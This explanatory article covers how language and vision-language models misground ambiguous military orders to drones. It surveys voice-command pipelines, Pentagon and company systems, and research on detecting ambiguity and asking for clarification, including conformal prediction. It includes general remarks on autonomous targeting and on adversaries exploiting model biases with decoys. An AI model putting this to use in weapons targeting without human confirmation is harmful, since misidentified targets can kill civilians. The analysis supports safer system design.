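# Ambiguous orders and grounding errors when language models interpret military instructions

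## How does a spoken or written order become a machine's action?

Natural-language control lets a person direct drones and other uncrewed vehicles by speaking or typing ordinary sentences instead of using a joystick or menus. It appeals to armed forces mostly because it could let one person direct many drones. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* explains that each drone now needs at least one trained operator for all but the most basic tasks, and that the Pentagon would like any servicemember to be able to direct a whole group. Krishnan and Ting, who built an Android interface for drone swarms in 2014, credit foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) with making the idea practical.

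Many newer systems use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that generates text one piece at a time. Each piece depends on the text before it, including the user's request. The output is only text, so other software has to link it to real places and times and to the vehicle's controls. A vision-language model also takes images as input, so it can output, for example, the position of a truck in a video frame.

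Grounding is linking a word or phrase to the particular thing, place or time it stands for. What a phrase stands for on a given occasion is its referent, so "the bridge" can have different referents in different valleys. A grounding error links the phrase to the wrong thing, place or time. It may not look like a malfunction, because a drone can fly normally and hold a steady picture of the wrong truck.

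### An order and its gaps

Take an invented order to a surveillance drone:

> "From 1400, watch the white truck near the north bridge. Do not cross the river unless Bravo Two reports contact."

Most soldiers would find nothing odd in it. Read as a specification for a machine, it is full of holes.

| Phrase | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| From 1400 | Local time or Zulu time (UTC)? In position by 1400, or taking off then? Until when? |
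| watch | From what distance and height? If the truck drives off, follow it or stay? |
| the white truck | What if there are two, or only a pale grey one? |
| near the north bridge | How near? A bridge with that name, the more northerly of two, or the one north of the speaker? |
| Do not cross the river | Does the ban cover only the drone, or also where it may point its camera? |
| unless Bravo Two reports contact | Who is Bravo Two today? Is "contact" a sighting or an exchange of fire? Does the report permit a crossing or require one, and for how long? |

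An instruction is underspecified when it leaves out something needed to choose among the actions that fit its words, and nearly every order is underspecified to some degree. People fill the gaps from the briefing, the map and what they know of the speaker. The order's two sentences can also conflict. If the truck drives over the bridge, the drone may be unable to both keep watching it and stay on its own side of the river, and the order does not specify which demand takes priority.

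The US military has in mind orders at least as hard as this example. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon's guidance to companies includes "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" and a longer order for vehicles to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". In *Team Players*, an article on language interfaces for uncrewed vehicles, Strachan cites another of the Pentagon's samples, "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure", which requires a person or a system to work out which vessel "that vessel" refers to.

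### From words to motion

Designs differ, but a system generally processes an order in five stages: it transcribes speech to text, converts the text into a structured task, matches words to objects and coordinates, translates the task into vehicle commands, and gets the operator's confirmation.

If the order is spoken, a speech recogniser first transcribes it. In the example order, it might transcribe "north bridge" as "Norris Bridge", or "Bravo Two" as "Bravo Ten". Breaking Defense judged in January 2026 that voice would probably be the hardest part of the Pentagon's project, because voice interfaces lagged behind text ones. Soldiers still want voice because it leaves their hands free and lets them look away from a screen.

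Next, software turns the transcript into a structured task, which is something like a form with named fields. The example might become:

```
action:     observe
target:     white truck
place:      north bridge
start:      14:00
end:        (none given)
forbidden:  cross river
exception:  contact report from Bravo Two
```

The software can leave the blank after "end" empty, ask the operator what belongs there, or fill in something plausible. Strachan worries that language models "tend to fill in gaps and make assumptions", when robots need exact tasking.

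The US Army's older Joint Understanding and Dialogue Interface, which Strachan also describes, filled in the form by using statistical classifiers to infer what a soldier wanted. Word2Wave and OceanChat, two university projects, use trained language models to write mission plans for underwater vehicles. *Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language* describes a method that builds a task from the operator's command and then executes it with predefined "mission primitives" (ready-made behaviours). A fixed set of behaviours prevents the software from generating a new manoeuvre, but the software can still apply the right manoeuvre to the wrong bridge.

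Grounding comes next, although many systems combine it with the previous step. Some phrases need only a lookup. UAS Vision's *Startup Figures the Best Way to Control Drones is Talking to Them*, a repost of a Forbes article, gives the sample command "Fly route Blue then go to point Echo", where the route and the point are already on the soldier's digital map. If only one point is named Echo, there is little to get wrong. Descriptions are harder to ground. New Atlas contrasts "move forward 10 meters", which the machine can carry out without a camera, with "find the red vehicle", which depends on what is in the camera's view and how many red vehicles are around. For the example order, software must find a bridge on a map and a truck in a video, then check that the two are near each other.

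A drone's autopilot accepts coordinates, headings, heights and speeds, so the grounded task still needs translating into commands for a particular vehicle. Mistakes here are of a duller kind, such as a swapped latitude and longitude or a wrong unit. They are easy to make. In a demonstration that Military Times (2025) attended, the operator sent a quadcopter up 125 feet and then 50 meters north of a soccer goal, two systems of units in one breath. (A soccer field usually has two goals as well. The article does not explain how the software settled on one.)

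Last, the operator confirms the machine's interpretation. This step works like a readback, the military practice of repeating an order to its sender so that the sender can correct it. If the screen shows only the words "white truck, north bridge", the operator will approve them because they match the order, even if the system has selected the wrong truck. The operator can see that error only if the screen shows which truck the system selected, with a pin on the map or a box around the truck in the video.

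Some systems combine these stages. Flaherty, in *Swarm control*, describes vision-language-action models, which take in video of a robot's surroundings and a text instruction and directly output instructions for the robot. This removes several handovers at which information might get lost, but it may also remove the intermediate form in which a person or a second program could have spotted that "north bridge" had been misinterpreted.

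### How small errors add up

Suppose each of the five stages handles 98% of orders correctly, and failures at different stages are independent. The chance that all five stages handle an order correctly is then 0.98^5, or about 90.4%, so nearly one order in ten goes wrong somewhere. To get the whole chain to 99%, each stage would have to reach about 99.8%. The 98% figure may be too high for the grounding stage, because the example order has at least four referents (a truck, a bridge, a river and a callsign). If the system identifies each of the four correctly 98% of the time, it gets all four right only about 92% of the time.

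Real stages do not fail independently, though, because what makes an order hard tends to affect several stages at once. The speech recogniser may misrecognise an unusual local name for the bridge, and the name may also be missing from the map. For given failure rates at each stage, this overlap reduces the share of orders with at least one failure. If five stages each fail on 2% of orders, that share can range from 2%, when all five fail on the same orders, to 10%, when no order fails at more than one stage. Independent failures give 9.6%, close to the maximum.

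When failures at different stages tend to occur together, an overall success rate can hide how often orders fail in bad conditions. As an invented example, suppose one order in ten is given amid gunfire, over a poor radio link, by a hurried speaker. Each stage fails 11% of the time for those orders and 1% of the time for the rest, so the average failure rate per stage is still 2%. The full chain then succeeds on 95% of ordinary orders and 56% of those given in bad conditions, or 91% overall. That 91% would be accurate but of very little use to a platoon under fire, which is a reason to ask under what conditions a success rate was measured before relying on it.

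Later stages can also correct earlier mistakes. Given a transcript that reads "Bravo too", a language model will very likely output "Bravo Two" because it favours plausible text. This doesn't help when the mistake is also plausible. If the transcript wrongly reads "south bridge" and the map has a south bridge, nothing in the later stages will look wrong.

Multiplying the stages' accuracies works least well for confirmation, because the operator is there to remove errors. With four stages at 98%, about 92% of orders reach the operator intact, and an operator who catches half of the bad ones raises the total to 96%. It is unclear whether half is realistic. An operator will notice a misreading that sends the drone out to sea, but could much more easily approve one that sends it to a different white truck beside a different bridge, which is also the mistake the software is more likely to make.

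### What companies and the Pentagon are building

The largest public effort is an American contest that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology firms, opened on 13 January 2026 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes a prize of up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution" across a fleet of mixed vehicles. Companies advance through a series of sprints and drop out if they fail to complete one. The Decoder reports five phases over six months, with the later ones extending to target acquisition and eventually engagement. A misread phrase could therefore do more harm in the later phases.

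The guidance that Breaking Defense quotes allows for links dropping out and calls for operators to have a realistic picture of communications and of what the vehicles are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control". Lost links matter for grounding because a drone out of radio range cannot ask for clarification. If "the white truck" turns out to fit two trucks after the link is lost, what the drone does will depend on whatever rule its software has for such cases.

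Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI had partnered with two of the companies selected to compete. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' voice commands into digital instructions, and would have no part in flying the swarm, integrating weapons or authorising targets. That limit is worth having, but it is less reassuring about misread orders, because misreadings begin in translation and vehicles that work perfectly will still carry out a wrong translation.

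The contest was due to take six months but had not finished after ten. On 19 November 2026, the Department of War announced progress without naming a winner. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports the department's statement that results will become public when the challenge is complete.

Fury, from the Californian start-up Scout AI, is the clearest example of a system built around a large model. In its press release, Scout AI (2026) describes a demonstration in Central California with a ground vehicle and several drones. A commander states an objective, Fury produces a mission plan, and the commander approves the plan before anything moves. Fury then tasks each vehicle and adjusts the plan as the situation changes. It uses each vehicle's documentation to generate instructions for that vehicle's interface in JSON, a standard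 text format for structured data. According to NextGen Defense, which worked from the company's footage, the drones searched for a target and one struck it while another kept watch.

In Scout AI's account, Fury gives the vehicles their tasks in natural language, so the commander's order may be interpreted twice, once when it becomes a plan and again when the vehicles act on their tasks. When one drone identifies the target vehicle, Fury redirects the others to support it, so one drone's mistaken identification can become the whole team's. The commander approves the plan before this, when it may contain only a description of the target. Scout AI says a human supervises the mission, but the release does not specify whether that person must confirm the particular vehicle before a strike.

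Anura, from Primordial Labs in Connecticut, uses no large language models and runs entirely on local hardware, its chief executive, Lee Ritholtz, told Military Times in March 2025. The software breaks a spoken request into a sequence of instructions, tracks their progress and passes them to whatever autonomy the drone already has. UAS Vision adds that the company tunes the software to the jargon of a particular military setting, that a tone tells the user when it fails to understand a command, and that a visual readback shows what it understood. If the software misinterprets a command without detecting the error, no tone sounds and the user has to notice the mistake in the readback.

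If Ritholtz's description still holds, measurements of large language models apply only partly to Anura. A system tuned to a narrow range of commands should be less likely to invent an end time, and perhaps more likely to reject an unusual phrasing. An order that refers to "the white truck" is still ambiguous when there are two.

Anura has also reached more soldiers than most such systems. Military Times put the Army's supply for 2025 at 8,000 licences or more. In *US Army to test UAS, UGV voice control through experimental units*, Roaten quotes the company as saying that these were for experimentation, testing and training, which is still some way from routine use in combat. Singsit (2026), in *GDLS and Primordial Labs partner on natural language vehicle control*, reported that the company had agreed to explore language control of combat vehicles with General Dynamics Land Systems, which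 makes the Abrams tank.

### No published error rate

As of early December 2026, no fielded system appears to have a published error rate for interpreting orders. Scout AI's release gives no accuracy figure, and neither do the published accounts of Anura. The evidence for both is company statements and company-staged demonstrations. A successful demonstration shows that the software can interpret an order correctly, but not how many attempts were made, how many sentences the operators had learned to avoid, or what happens when there is a second truck in the field.

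The Army tests some of this technology itself. Breaking Defense reported that Scout AI and two other firms shared $15.5 million to fit their autonomy software to the Army's Infantry Squad Vehicles, and that soldiers were due to evaluate the prototypes in May 2026. But a vehicle that reliably drives to the wrong grid square would still score well on many measures of autonomy.

A useful measure of accuracy would count orders rather than missions, and would record separately whether the software got the object, place, time and conditions right. It would give the error rate both before and after the operator's confirmation, because a low rate after confirmation could mean either that the software made few errors or that the operator corrected many. The Orchestrator results could supply these numbers, though the November announcement does not specify what they will contain.

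## What does a machine do when a description fits more than one object?

Suppose the drone in the example order reaches the north bridge and finds three white trucks. "The white truck" implies there is only one. A soldier in the drone's position would probably radio back to ask which truck to watch, but many vision-language models would pick one of the three without comment.

When a phrase fits several objects, the software can fail to detect the ambiguity, and it can pick an object that the speaker did not mean. Either failure can occur without the other, so they need separate measurements. For example, a system that does not detect the ambiguity may still pick the right truck by chance. Most experiments measure only one of the two failures, and none of those described below used military orders.

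### How software scores the candidates

Software that grounds a phrase in an image usually outputs a bounding box, a rectangle around the object. The box normally counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

In one common design, the software proposes many boxes and scores each against the phrase. It turns the phrase and the contents of each box into long lists of numbers, using encoders whose training pushed matching texts and images towards similar lists. The more similar the lists, the higher the score. A standard formula can then convert the scores into shares that add up to one:

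```
share of candidate i = exp(score i) / (exp(score 1) + ... + exp(score n))
```

If the three trucks score 7.1, 7.0 and 7.0, their shares are about 36%, 32% and 32%. The extra 0.1 might come from a patch of sunlight on one roof. A program built to return the best match outputs the first truck, and unless it also outputs the shares, later stages cannot detect that the result was nearly a three-way tie.

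The shares can also hide a bad match, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0 give exactly the same shares as before. If the white truck has driven off and three dark vans remain, the program still picks one of them as the best match. Similarly, in *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions* (2015), an early model given the phrase "the woman in white" selected a woman in black because it could not handle an absent object.

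Systems return a single box largely because the standard datasets paired every phrase with exactly one object, so systems lost no points for always returning one box. *GREC* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset that also has phrases fitting several objects or none. It also tested different output rules on MDETR, an older system that proposes 100 boxes per image. On the phrases with several targets or none, returning only the top box gave a fully correct answer 0% of the time, because a single box can't be fully correct for those phrases. Returning every box with a confidence above 0.9 raised that to 51%. Systems that scored around 85% on the older single-object tests scored between 27% and 58% on the new dataset, even after He and colleagues had adapted them to return several boxes.

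Many newer vision-language models skip the list of candidates and generate the position as text, one coordinate at a time. Once such a model has output the left edge of one truck, the remaining coordinates tend to describe that same truck. It can output several boxes if prompted to, but an order about "the white truck" is worded as if there were only one.

*RAcQUEt* (Testoni, Plank and Fernández, 2024) contains 500 questions about photographs, such as "What color is the bus?" for a picture with several buses. It avoids pictures in which one object clearly stands out. People asked which object was meant, or described several, in 91% of their responses. GPT-4o, the best of the models tested, did so in 43%. When models described a single object, it was the largest or the most central one about 77% of the time, compared with 44% to 52% for random choice. In a drone's image, the largest and most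 central truck is often the one nearest the camera, and that has little to do with which truck the speaker meant.

The same experiments suggest that the models often had the information they needed. When Testoni and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, its reasoning mentioned several possible objects in 69% of cases, but its final answers rarely did. The models tested date from 2024. Newer ones do better on many visual tasks, but the 2026 results below show that the problem persists.

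### Four kinds of ambiguity, and pointing

In *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection*, Ding, Tang and colleagues (2026) call an instruction ambiguous if a robot must either make a hazardous guess or ask for clarification. They distinguish four types of ambiguity. The military examples in the table are invented.

| Type | What is unclear | Household example | Military example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Several objects belong to the named class | "the cup" | "Watch the truck", with three trucks at the bridge |
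| Attribute | The description is subjective or relative | "the large chair" | "Follow the big truck", with two of nearly the same size |
| Spatial | The relation depends on the viewpoint | "to the left of" | "Watch the truck left of the bridge", from a soldier facing north to a drone facing south |
| Action | The verb allows conflicting actions | "deal with the cup" | "Take care of the white truck", which could mean protect it or destroy it |

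An order can contain more than one type of ambiguity. If it refers to "the white truck" and there are three identical white trucks, that is plainly instance ambiguity. But if one truck is cream and another is grey with dust, it is also unclear what counts as white.

Counting candidates may not reveal spatial ambiguity. If a soldier facing north refers to "the truck on the left", he means the truck to the west. A drone facing south may find exactly one truck on its own left, to the east, and score it highly, so the software has no tie to detect. An unclear action is a different problem, because the software can identify the right truck and still do the wrong thing to it.

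Words such as "that one" get most of their meaning from outside the sentence. *MM-Conv* (2026) synchronises speech with gaze and gesture in a dataset of 4,211 references from 6.7 hours of conversation, including "this one here" and "it". People look at and point to things as they name them, and listeners use those cues. A soldier who points and says "that one" gives the person alongside a complete instruction, but a drone that receives only the audio has almost no information about which object the soldier means.

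### Noticing that a phrase is ambiguous

Ding and colleagues built a test that measures only whether a model notices ambiguity. The model must label each of 22,081 instructions, set in 703 scanned indoor scenes, as ambiguous or unambiguous. Three annotators judged every instruction, and the dataset includes only those on which all three agreed. This makes the labels reliable but removes borderline cases, which are common in real orders.

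About 53% of the instructions are ambiguous, so a program that called everything ambiguous would score 53%. Ten existing models scored between 48% and 64%, and six fell below 53%. Most leaned heavily towards one answer. LLaVA-NeXT-Video recognised 98% of the clear instructions as clear but flagged only 3% of those with several matching objects, so in the field it would almost never warn operators. LLaVA-Video flagged 90% of the instructions with several matching objects but recognised only 21% of the clear ones as clear, so operators would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

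Ding and colleagues also built their own system, AmbiVer. It searches several camera views for objects that fit the phrase, merges views of the same object, and passes the candidates to a vision-language model along with an overhead picture of the scene. Its accuracy was 66%, but fell to 59% without the merging step, because one object seen from two angles looked like two and made the phrase seem ambiguous. Footage from a drone circling a truck would cause the same error.

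Training helped much more than model design. After fine-tuning (further training) on instructions from this dataset, the ten existing models scored 77% to 83% on scenes held out from training, and AmbiVer scored 85% on the same scenes. This suggests that a lack of suitable examples contributed a lot to the poor original scores, and an army could in principle supply such examples. The experiment doesn't show how often the models would choose the wrong object, because they never had to select one.

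*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) removes vision as a source of error by describing kitchens as written lists of objects. The dataset has 1,000 pairs of tasks, each with a clear and an ambiguous version. In one pair, the clear task is to pour coffee into a ceramic mug, and the ambiguous one specifies only "a mug" in a kitchen that also has a glass one. The study tested four language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3) with five methods for deciding whether to ask for help.

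Most combinations asked either nearly every time or hardly ever, whichever version of the task they received. In the results table, the best combination listed more options for the ambiguous version in 44% of pairs. (The accompanying text puts most methods below 10%, which does not match the table.) Where the ambiguity was over a definite set of objects, such as the two mugs, the overlap between the options listed and the objects that fitted was under 20% for every method. All four models are now old, but they had a complete and accurate inventory of the room, which no drone will have, and they still mostly treated "a mug" and "a ceramic mug" alike.

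Ivanova and colleagues checked whether a model's options included the intended action, but they did not have a robot pick up a mug, so this experiment does not measure how often a robot picks up the wrong object either.

*CLUE* (Abrini and Chetouani, 2026) looked for signs of ambiguity inside a vision-language model. Such a model divides an image into patches and computes attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on each patch. *CLUE* took these weights from a middle layer of PaliGemma 2, a small Google model, and averaged them over the words of the instruction to get a 32-by-32 map of the image. With two apples on a table, "detect the apple" produced a peak over each apple, while "detect the red apple" produced only one peak. A second small network, trained on such maps, output the probability that the instruction was ambiguous.

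On 200 instructions paired with real photographs, the map reader was right 73% of the time. It flagged 87% of the ambiguous instructions, and about a third of its warnings were false. A version that answered yes or no after more extensive fine-tuning was right 83% of the time, but models trained to answer that way produced noisy maps that were hard to interpret. The less accurate version has some military appeal, because a map with peaks over two trucks shows an operator which objects the instruction could refer to.

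The same work measured object selection separately. Even with the whole conversation, including a person's answers to clarifying questions, a model drew a correct box only 76% of the time. Some of the incorrect boxes may have been around the right object but imprecisely drawn. The 76% figure does not measure how often the model would choose the wrong object without those answers.

### Choosing the right object

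*Seeing Isn't Resolving* (Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same instructions to measure how well models notice ambiguity and how well they choose an object. It has 480 Japanese instructions written for images from a robot's viewpoint, each with a preceding dialogue. Japanese speakers often leave out the object of a verb, so "take" can be a whole request. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL, an open model from China and the strongest tested.

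| Source of ambiguity | Flagged as ambiguous | Right object, instruction only | Right object, with dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several objects of the same kind | 33% | 55% | 62% |
| Several objects with the same attribute | 55% | 53% | 67% |
| A pronoun such as "it" | 97% | 21% | 64% |
| An omitted object | 100% | 24% | 84% |

The model flagged nearly every pronoun and omission, which are visible in the text. It missed two-thirds of the cases in which the text looked complete and the image held duplicates. "The white truck" is that kind of case. Dialogue did most for pronouns and omissions, where earlier turns can name the missing object, and least for duplicates. (A quarter of the ambiguous instructions came with dialogue that did not settle the matter, so even a perfect system could not count on reaching 100%.)

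One remedy is to ask the model for every object that fits and let the operator choose. In *Recognizing Dialogue Ambiguity via Candidate Set Visual Grounding*, Inadumi, Lee and Yoshino (2026) tested this with 18 models on everyday photographs, using a prompt that explicitly asked for all plausible objects. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of the model's boxes that were correct with the share of correct objects it found. The two versions of GPT-5.6 did best, at 0.65. Human annotators working independently agreed with each other at about 0.94.

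The models' lists were mostly accurate but incomplete. Once the dialogue had narrowed the possibilities to one, Qwen3.5 27B found the object 82% of the time, the best result of all 18 models. It scored only 0.44 when several objects still fit, because it tended to settle on too few candidates too early. More detailed instructions helped the larger models find more of the objects. An incomplete list could be worse than none, because if three trucks fit and the screen shows two, the operator may well choose between those two and never learn about the third.

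The best evidence on phrases like "that one" comes from a robot in a mock home. In *Take That for Me*, Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) had a person point at one of 114 mapped objects and ask for it in one of three ways, such as "Bring me that stuffed pig", "Bring me that doll" or just "Bring me that". For each object, the robot multiplied three probabilities based on how well the object matched the words, how well its position fitted the demonstrative (Japanese has different words for things near the speaker, near the listener and far from both), and how close it lay to the line from the speaker's eye through the wrist. If the speaker was out of view, the robot turned towards the voice. It then used GPT-4o to examine the top five candidates and could ask one question.

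The robot identified the right object for 63% of the most detailed requests, 60% of those that named only the kind of object, and 37% of those that said only "that". For the same three kinds of request, people in the robot's place were right 97%, 93% and 67% of the time without asking anything, and 100%, 100% and 93% of the time if they could ask. Without asking its question, the robot was right for 13% of the requests that said only "that".

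This experiment measured the robot's final choice, not whether it recognised that a request was unclear. The robot had to choose an object after asking one question, and it chose wrongly for 42 of 90 requests (47%). In 23 of those 42 cases, the right object was among its five most likely candidates. Oyama's team attributes some of these errors to poor questions from GPT-4o, which kept asking what the object was for.

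Models also pick the wrong object for reasons other than ambiguity. In *CRAG-MM-Diagnostics* (2026), clearer phrasing improved the results of Qwen models but not those of Llama and GPT-5-mini, which had trouble locating objects. When ambiguity is the cause, resolving it helps. In *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction* (2025), a real robot's success rate rose from 69.6% to 97.1% when a second model first checked for ambiguity and asked the user about it.

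### From the kitchen to the battlefield

The same scoring problem applies to drones, because a program that must return one box will do so even when the description fits several objects. The error rates will be different for drones, since the task differs, mostly in ways that make it harder.

Distance is the easiest factor to measure. In the dataset of He and colleagues, the average object fills about 10% of the image. In *UniRef-UAV*, Tian, Xie and colleagues (2026) assembled 48,470 drone images from 22 public sources, and the average object in these fills 1.3%. One of the team works at the Chinese military's Rocket Force University of Engineering. The team trained the same detector on different data and tested it on their drone images. Training on ground-level photographs produced exactly the right set of boxes for 12% of queries. Training on the drone images raised that to 47%, and adding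 a reference picture of the target raised it to 55%.

The results are more worrying when the target is absent. Without a reference picture, the detector trained on drone images correctly returned nothing in 51% of cases and marked something that did not fit the query in the rest. With a reference picture, it correctly returned nothing in 94% of cases. Armies often have a photograph of what they are looking for, but a photograph of a white truck will do little to distinguish between three white trucks of the same model.

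Other aerial tests are less informative about ambiguity than their subject suggests. The annotators for *DVGBench* (2026) chose drone images with distinctive objects, and the descriptions in *Towards Accurate UAV Image Perception* (2025) let a reader identify each target uniquely. A high score on either therefore doesn't show what a model does when a description fits three white trucks. *RefDrone* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer because it includes small targets and phrases that fit several objects or none. However, its multi-object phrases are meant to pick out several objects, so they don't test what a model does when a phrase meant for one truck also fits others.

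Few studies have tested ambiguity itself in outdoor scenes. *OpenNav* (2025) used street scenes with several similar objects and found that a text-only method did much worse when the instruction was ambiguous, while one that also used images kept a high success rate. Ding's team tried its ambiguity test on three outdoor scenes (a bicycle, a garden and a tree stump), all very different from a road full of vehicles. The existing models scored between 36% and 72%, and AmbiVer scored 75%.

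Poor images lack the details that distinguish similar objects. Dust and dusk can make a pale grey truck look white. A thermal camera records heat rather than colour, so the word "white" may match nothing in the picture, or match any hot object that the display shows in white. The software also cannot flag a duplicate it has not detected, so if trees hide two of the three trucks, it will treat "the white truck" as unambiguous.

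Moving objects are another problem. AmbiVer merges sightings of an object if the lines of sight from different views pass within 30 centimetres of each other. That works for a chair, but a truck at 50 km/h covers 30 centimetres in about a fiftieth of a second, so two sightings taken a moment apart could look like two trucks. The software could also mistake one truck for the other if two pass each other behind a building. Oyama's robot had similar trouble indoors, because its map went out of date when somebody moved an object.

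Pointing also becomes less precise with distance. If a soldier's pointing is off by five degrees, the error at three metres is about 26 centimetres, which may still be small enough to identify the right cup in a living room. At 500 metres, the error is about 44 metres, which is wide enough to include several vehicles.

Mugs look alike by accident, but an enemy may create confusion deliberately by using decoys or driving the most common vehicle in the district. An opponent who learned that a system favours large, central objects could park a large decoy in a central position. Civilian traffic also contains many lookalikes, which can fool people too. In Kabul in 2021, US forces mistakenly struck a white Toyota driven by an aid worker.

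The speaker may also not know that the order is ambiguous. Testoni's team makes this point about people with impaired vision, who may ask about "the bus" without knowing that there are several. Similarly, a soldier behind a wall may see only one white truck from the street when the drone's camera shows three.

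## Can a model tell when it should ask instead of act?

If the soldier can see only one white truck, only the drone's software can detect the other two. It must then either go ahead or radio back with a question. The model's confidence is often a poor guide to this choice. A near tie between the three trucks would be a clear reason to ask, but models often strongly favor one reading of an order that has several. The trucks might get 97%, 2% and 1%, perhaps because one looks largest in the picture. Software that asks only when confidence is low would then go ahead without asking, even though the model may have picked the wrong truck.

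### Confidence and calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it picks a truck with 90% confidence on each of 100 orders. If about 90 of the picks are right, the model is calibrated at that level, and if only 60 are right, it is overconfident. When three trucks fit the words equally well and nothing else distinguishes them, a calibrated model would give each a probability of about one third.

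Calibration matters because the software has to weigh the burden of asking a question against the risk of a mistake, and needs a reliable estimate of that risk. If watching the wrong truck is as bad as asking 20 questions, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 5%. A model that is 97% confident will not ask, because its estimate of that chance is only 3%. But if picks made with that confidence are right only 70% of the time, the actual chance is 30%, six times the threshold for asking.

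To pick out the orders that need a question, a model has to be less confident on ambiguous orders than on clear ones, as well as calibrated. A model that gives 70% to its choice on every order, and is right on 70% of them, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which orders are ambiguous.

### Conformal prediction, with four trucks

The best-known attempt to turn a model's confidence into a rule for asking is KnowNo, introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023). KnowNo was built around PaLM 2, a Google language model that is now outdated, but later work still uses the method.

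KnowNo gives the language model an instruction and a written description of the scene. The model generates four possible actions, A to D, and the software adds a fifth option, E, for "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the software takes the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option. It compares letters instead of whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length, which would put long options at a disadvantage.

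These confidences may be badly calibrated. KnowNo corrects for that with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past examples whose right answers people have supplied. The user chooses a tolerable failure rate, ε, and the software does the following with N examples:

```
score of example i = 1 - confidence in its true option
k = (N + 1) x (1 - ε), rounded up
q = the k-th lowest score
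for a new order, keep every option with confidence of at least 1 - q
```

A high score means that the model assigned low confidence to the correct option. If only one option remains after the last step, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it shows the remaining options to a person, who chooses one.

Suppose there are nine past orders and the allowed failure rate is 20%. The model's confidence in the true option was 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 25% and 10%. Then k is 10 × 0.8, or 8, and the eighth-lowest score is 1 − 0.25, or 0.75, so the drone should keep every option with a confidence of at least 25%. A new order arrives, and the camera shows four candidate trucks.

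| Option | Confidence | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| A: truck beside the bridge | 41% | Yes |
| B: truck on the approach road | 30% | Yes |
| C: truck under the trees | 17% | No |
| D: pale grey truck | 8% | No |
| E: not listed | 4% | No |

The drone asks whether the soldier means A or B. If truck A had scored 80%, no other option could have reached 25%, and the drone would have followed A without asking. If a stricter user set the failure rate at 10%, k would be 9, the threshold would drop to 10%, and the drone would also ask about truck C. Lowering the failure rate therefore makes the lists of options longer and the drone interrupt the soldier more often.

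### What the guarantee covers

If new orders come from the same conditions as the past examples, the surviving options will include the true one at least 1 − ε of the time. This holds however poor the model's confidences are, because a worse model leads to more questions. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E and against A and B. GPT-3.5 still met an 85% target, but it needed help on 86% of tasks, compared with 67% for PaLM 2.

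A robot using PaLM 2 in an office kitchen chose the right plan 87% of the time when it could ask a person for help and 62% of the time when it always followed its top option without asking. It completed 76% of tasks with help and 51% without, since a robot can also fail to carry out a correct plan.

The guarantee is an average over all orders, so a target of 85% does not guarantee 85% success on the orders the robot carries out without asking. Up to 15 orders in 100 may go wrong. If the robot asks about 67 of the 100, all 15 failures could in principle be among the 33 it carries out without asking, which would make nearly half of those actions mistakes. The method also counts all failures equally, whether the drone photographs the wrong truck or attacks it.

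High targets require many examples. With fewer than 99 examples, the formula can guarantee 99% only by keeping every option every time, and 99.9% requires at least 999. A small set can also be unrepresentative by chance, so Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and adjusted the threshold so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of the sets they might have drawn. Labelling 400 single-step examples took them about an hour and a half. An army could also label examples quickly, but it would find it much harder to collect orders and footage that resemble the next operation.

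The guarantee is most likely to fail when new orders don't resemble the past ones. Suppose the nine past orders came from a training range in summer, and the drone now flies over a snowy valley full of similar vehicles. If the true truck gets less than 25% confidence on four orders in ten, the drone will leave it off the list for those orders. The threshold and the advertised 80% would stay the same, even though the list would include the true truck only 60% of the time. An enemy can also change the conditions deliberately by putting out decoys.

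The list of options may also lack the right one. Option E helps if the language model overlooks a truck in the scene description, provided the model gives E enough confidence for KnowNo to keep it. It helps little if the camera software misses the truck, because KnowNo treats the written description as complete. Ren and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They also assume that the person who answers will answer correctly, which a soldier behind a wall may be unable to do.

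### Detectors after KnowNo

This family of methods has done poorly in later tests. Ivanova and colleagues ran KnowNo and two related methods on their paired kitchen tasks. One of the two, *LBAP* (2024), also weighs whether each action is feasible. They first repeated a KnowNo experiment on its original, simpler tasks and got much the same result, with 79% success and requests for help on 80% of tasks. On the paired tasks, the models, especially the GPT ones, were far more confident in their top option than in any other, so the list of options usually shrank to one. Prompting the model to label its answer "certain" or "uncertain" was more accurate than conformal prediction in most cases.

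No confidence threshold can separate clear orders from ambiguous ones if the model assigns 99% probability to its top choice in both cases. Moving the threshold only switches the robot from almost never asking to almost always asking. Conformal prediction doesn't prevent this, because a robot that asks about every order still meets the method's guarantee.

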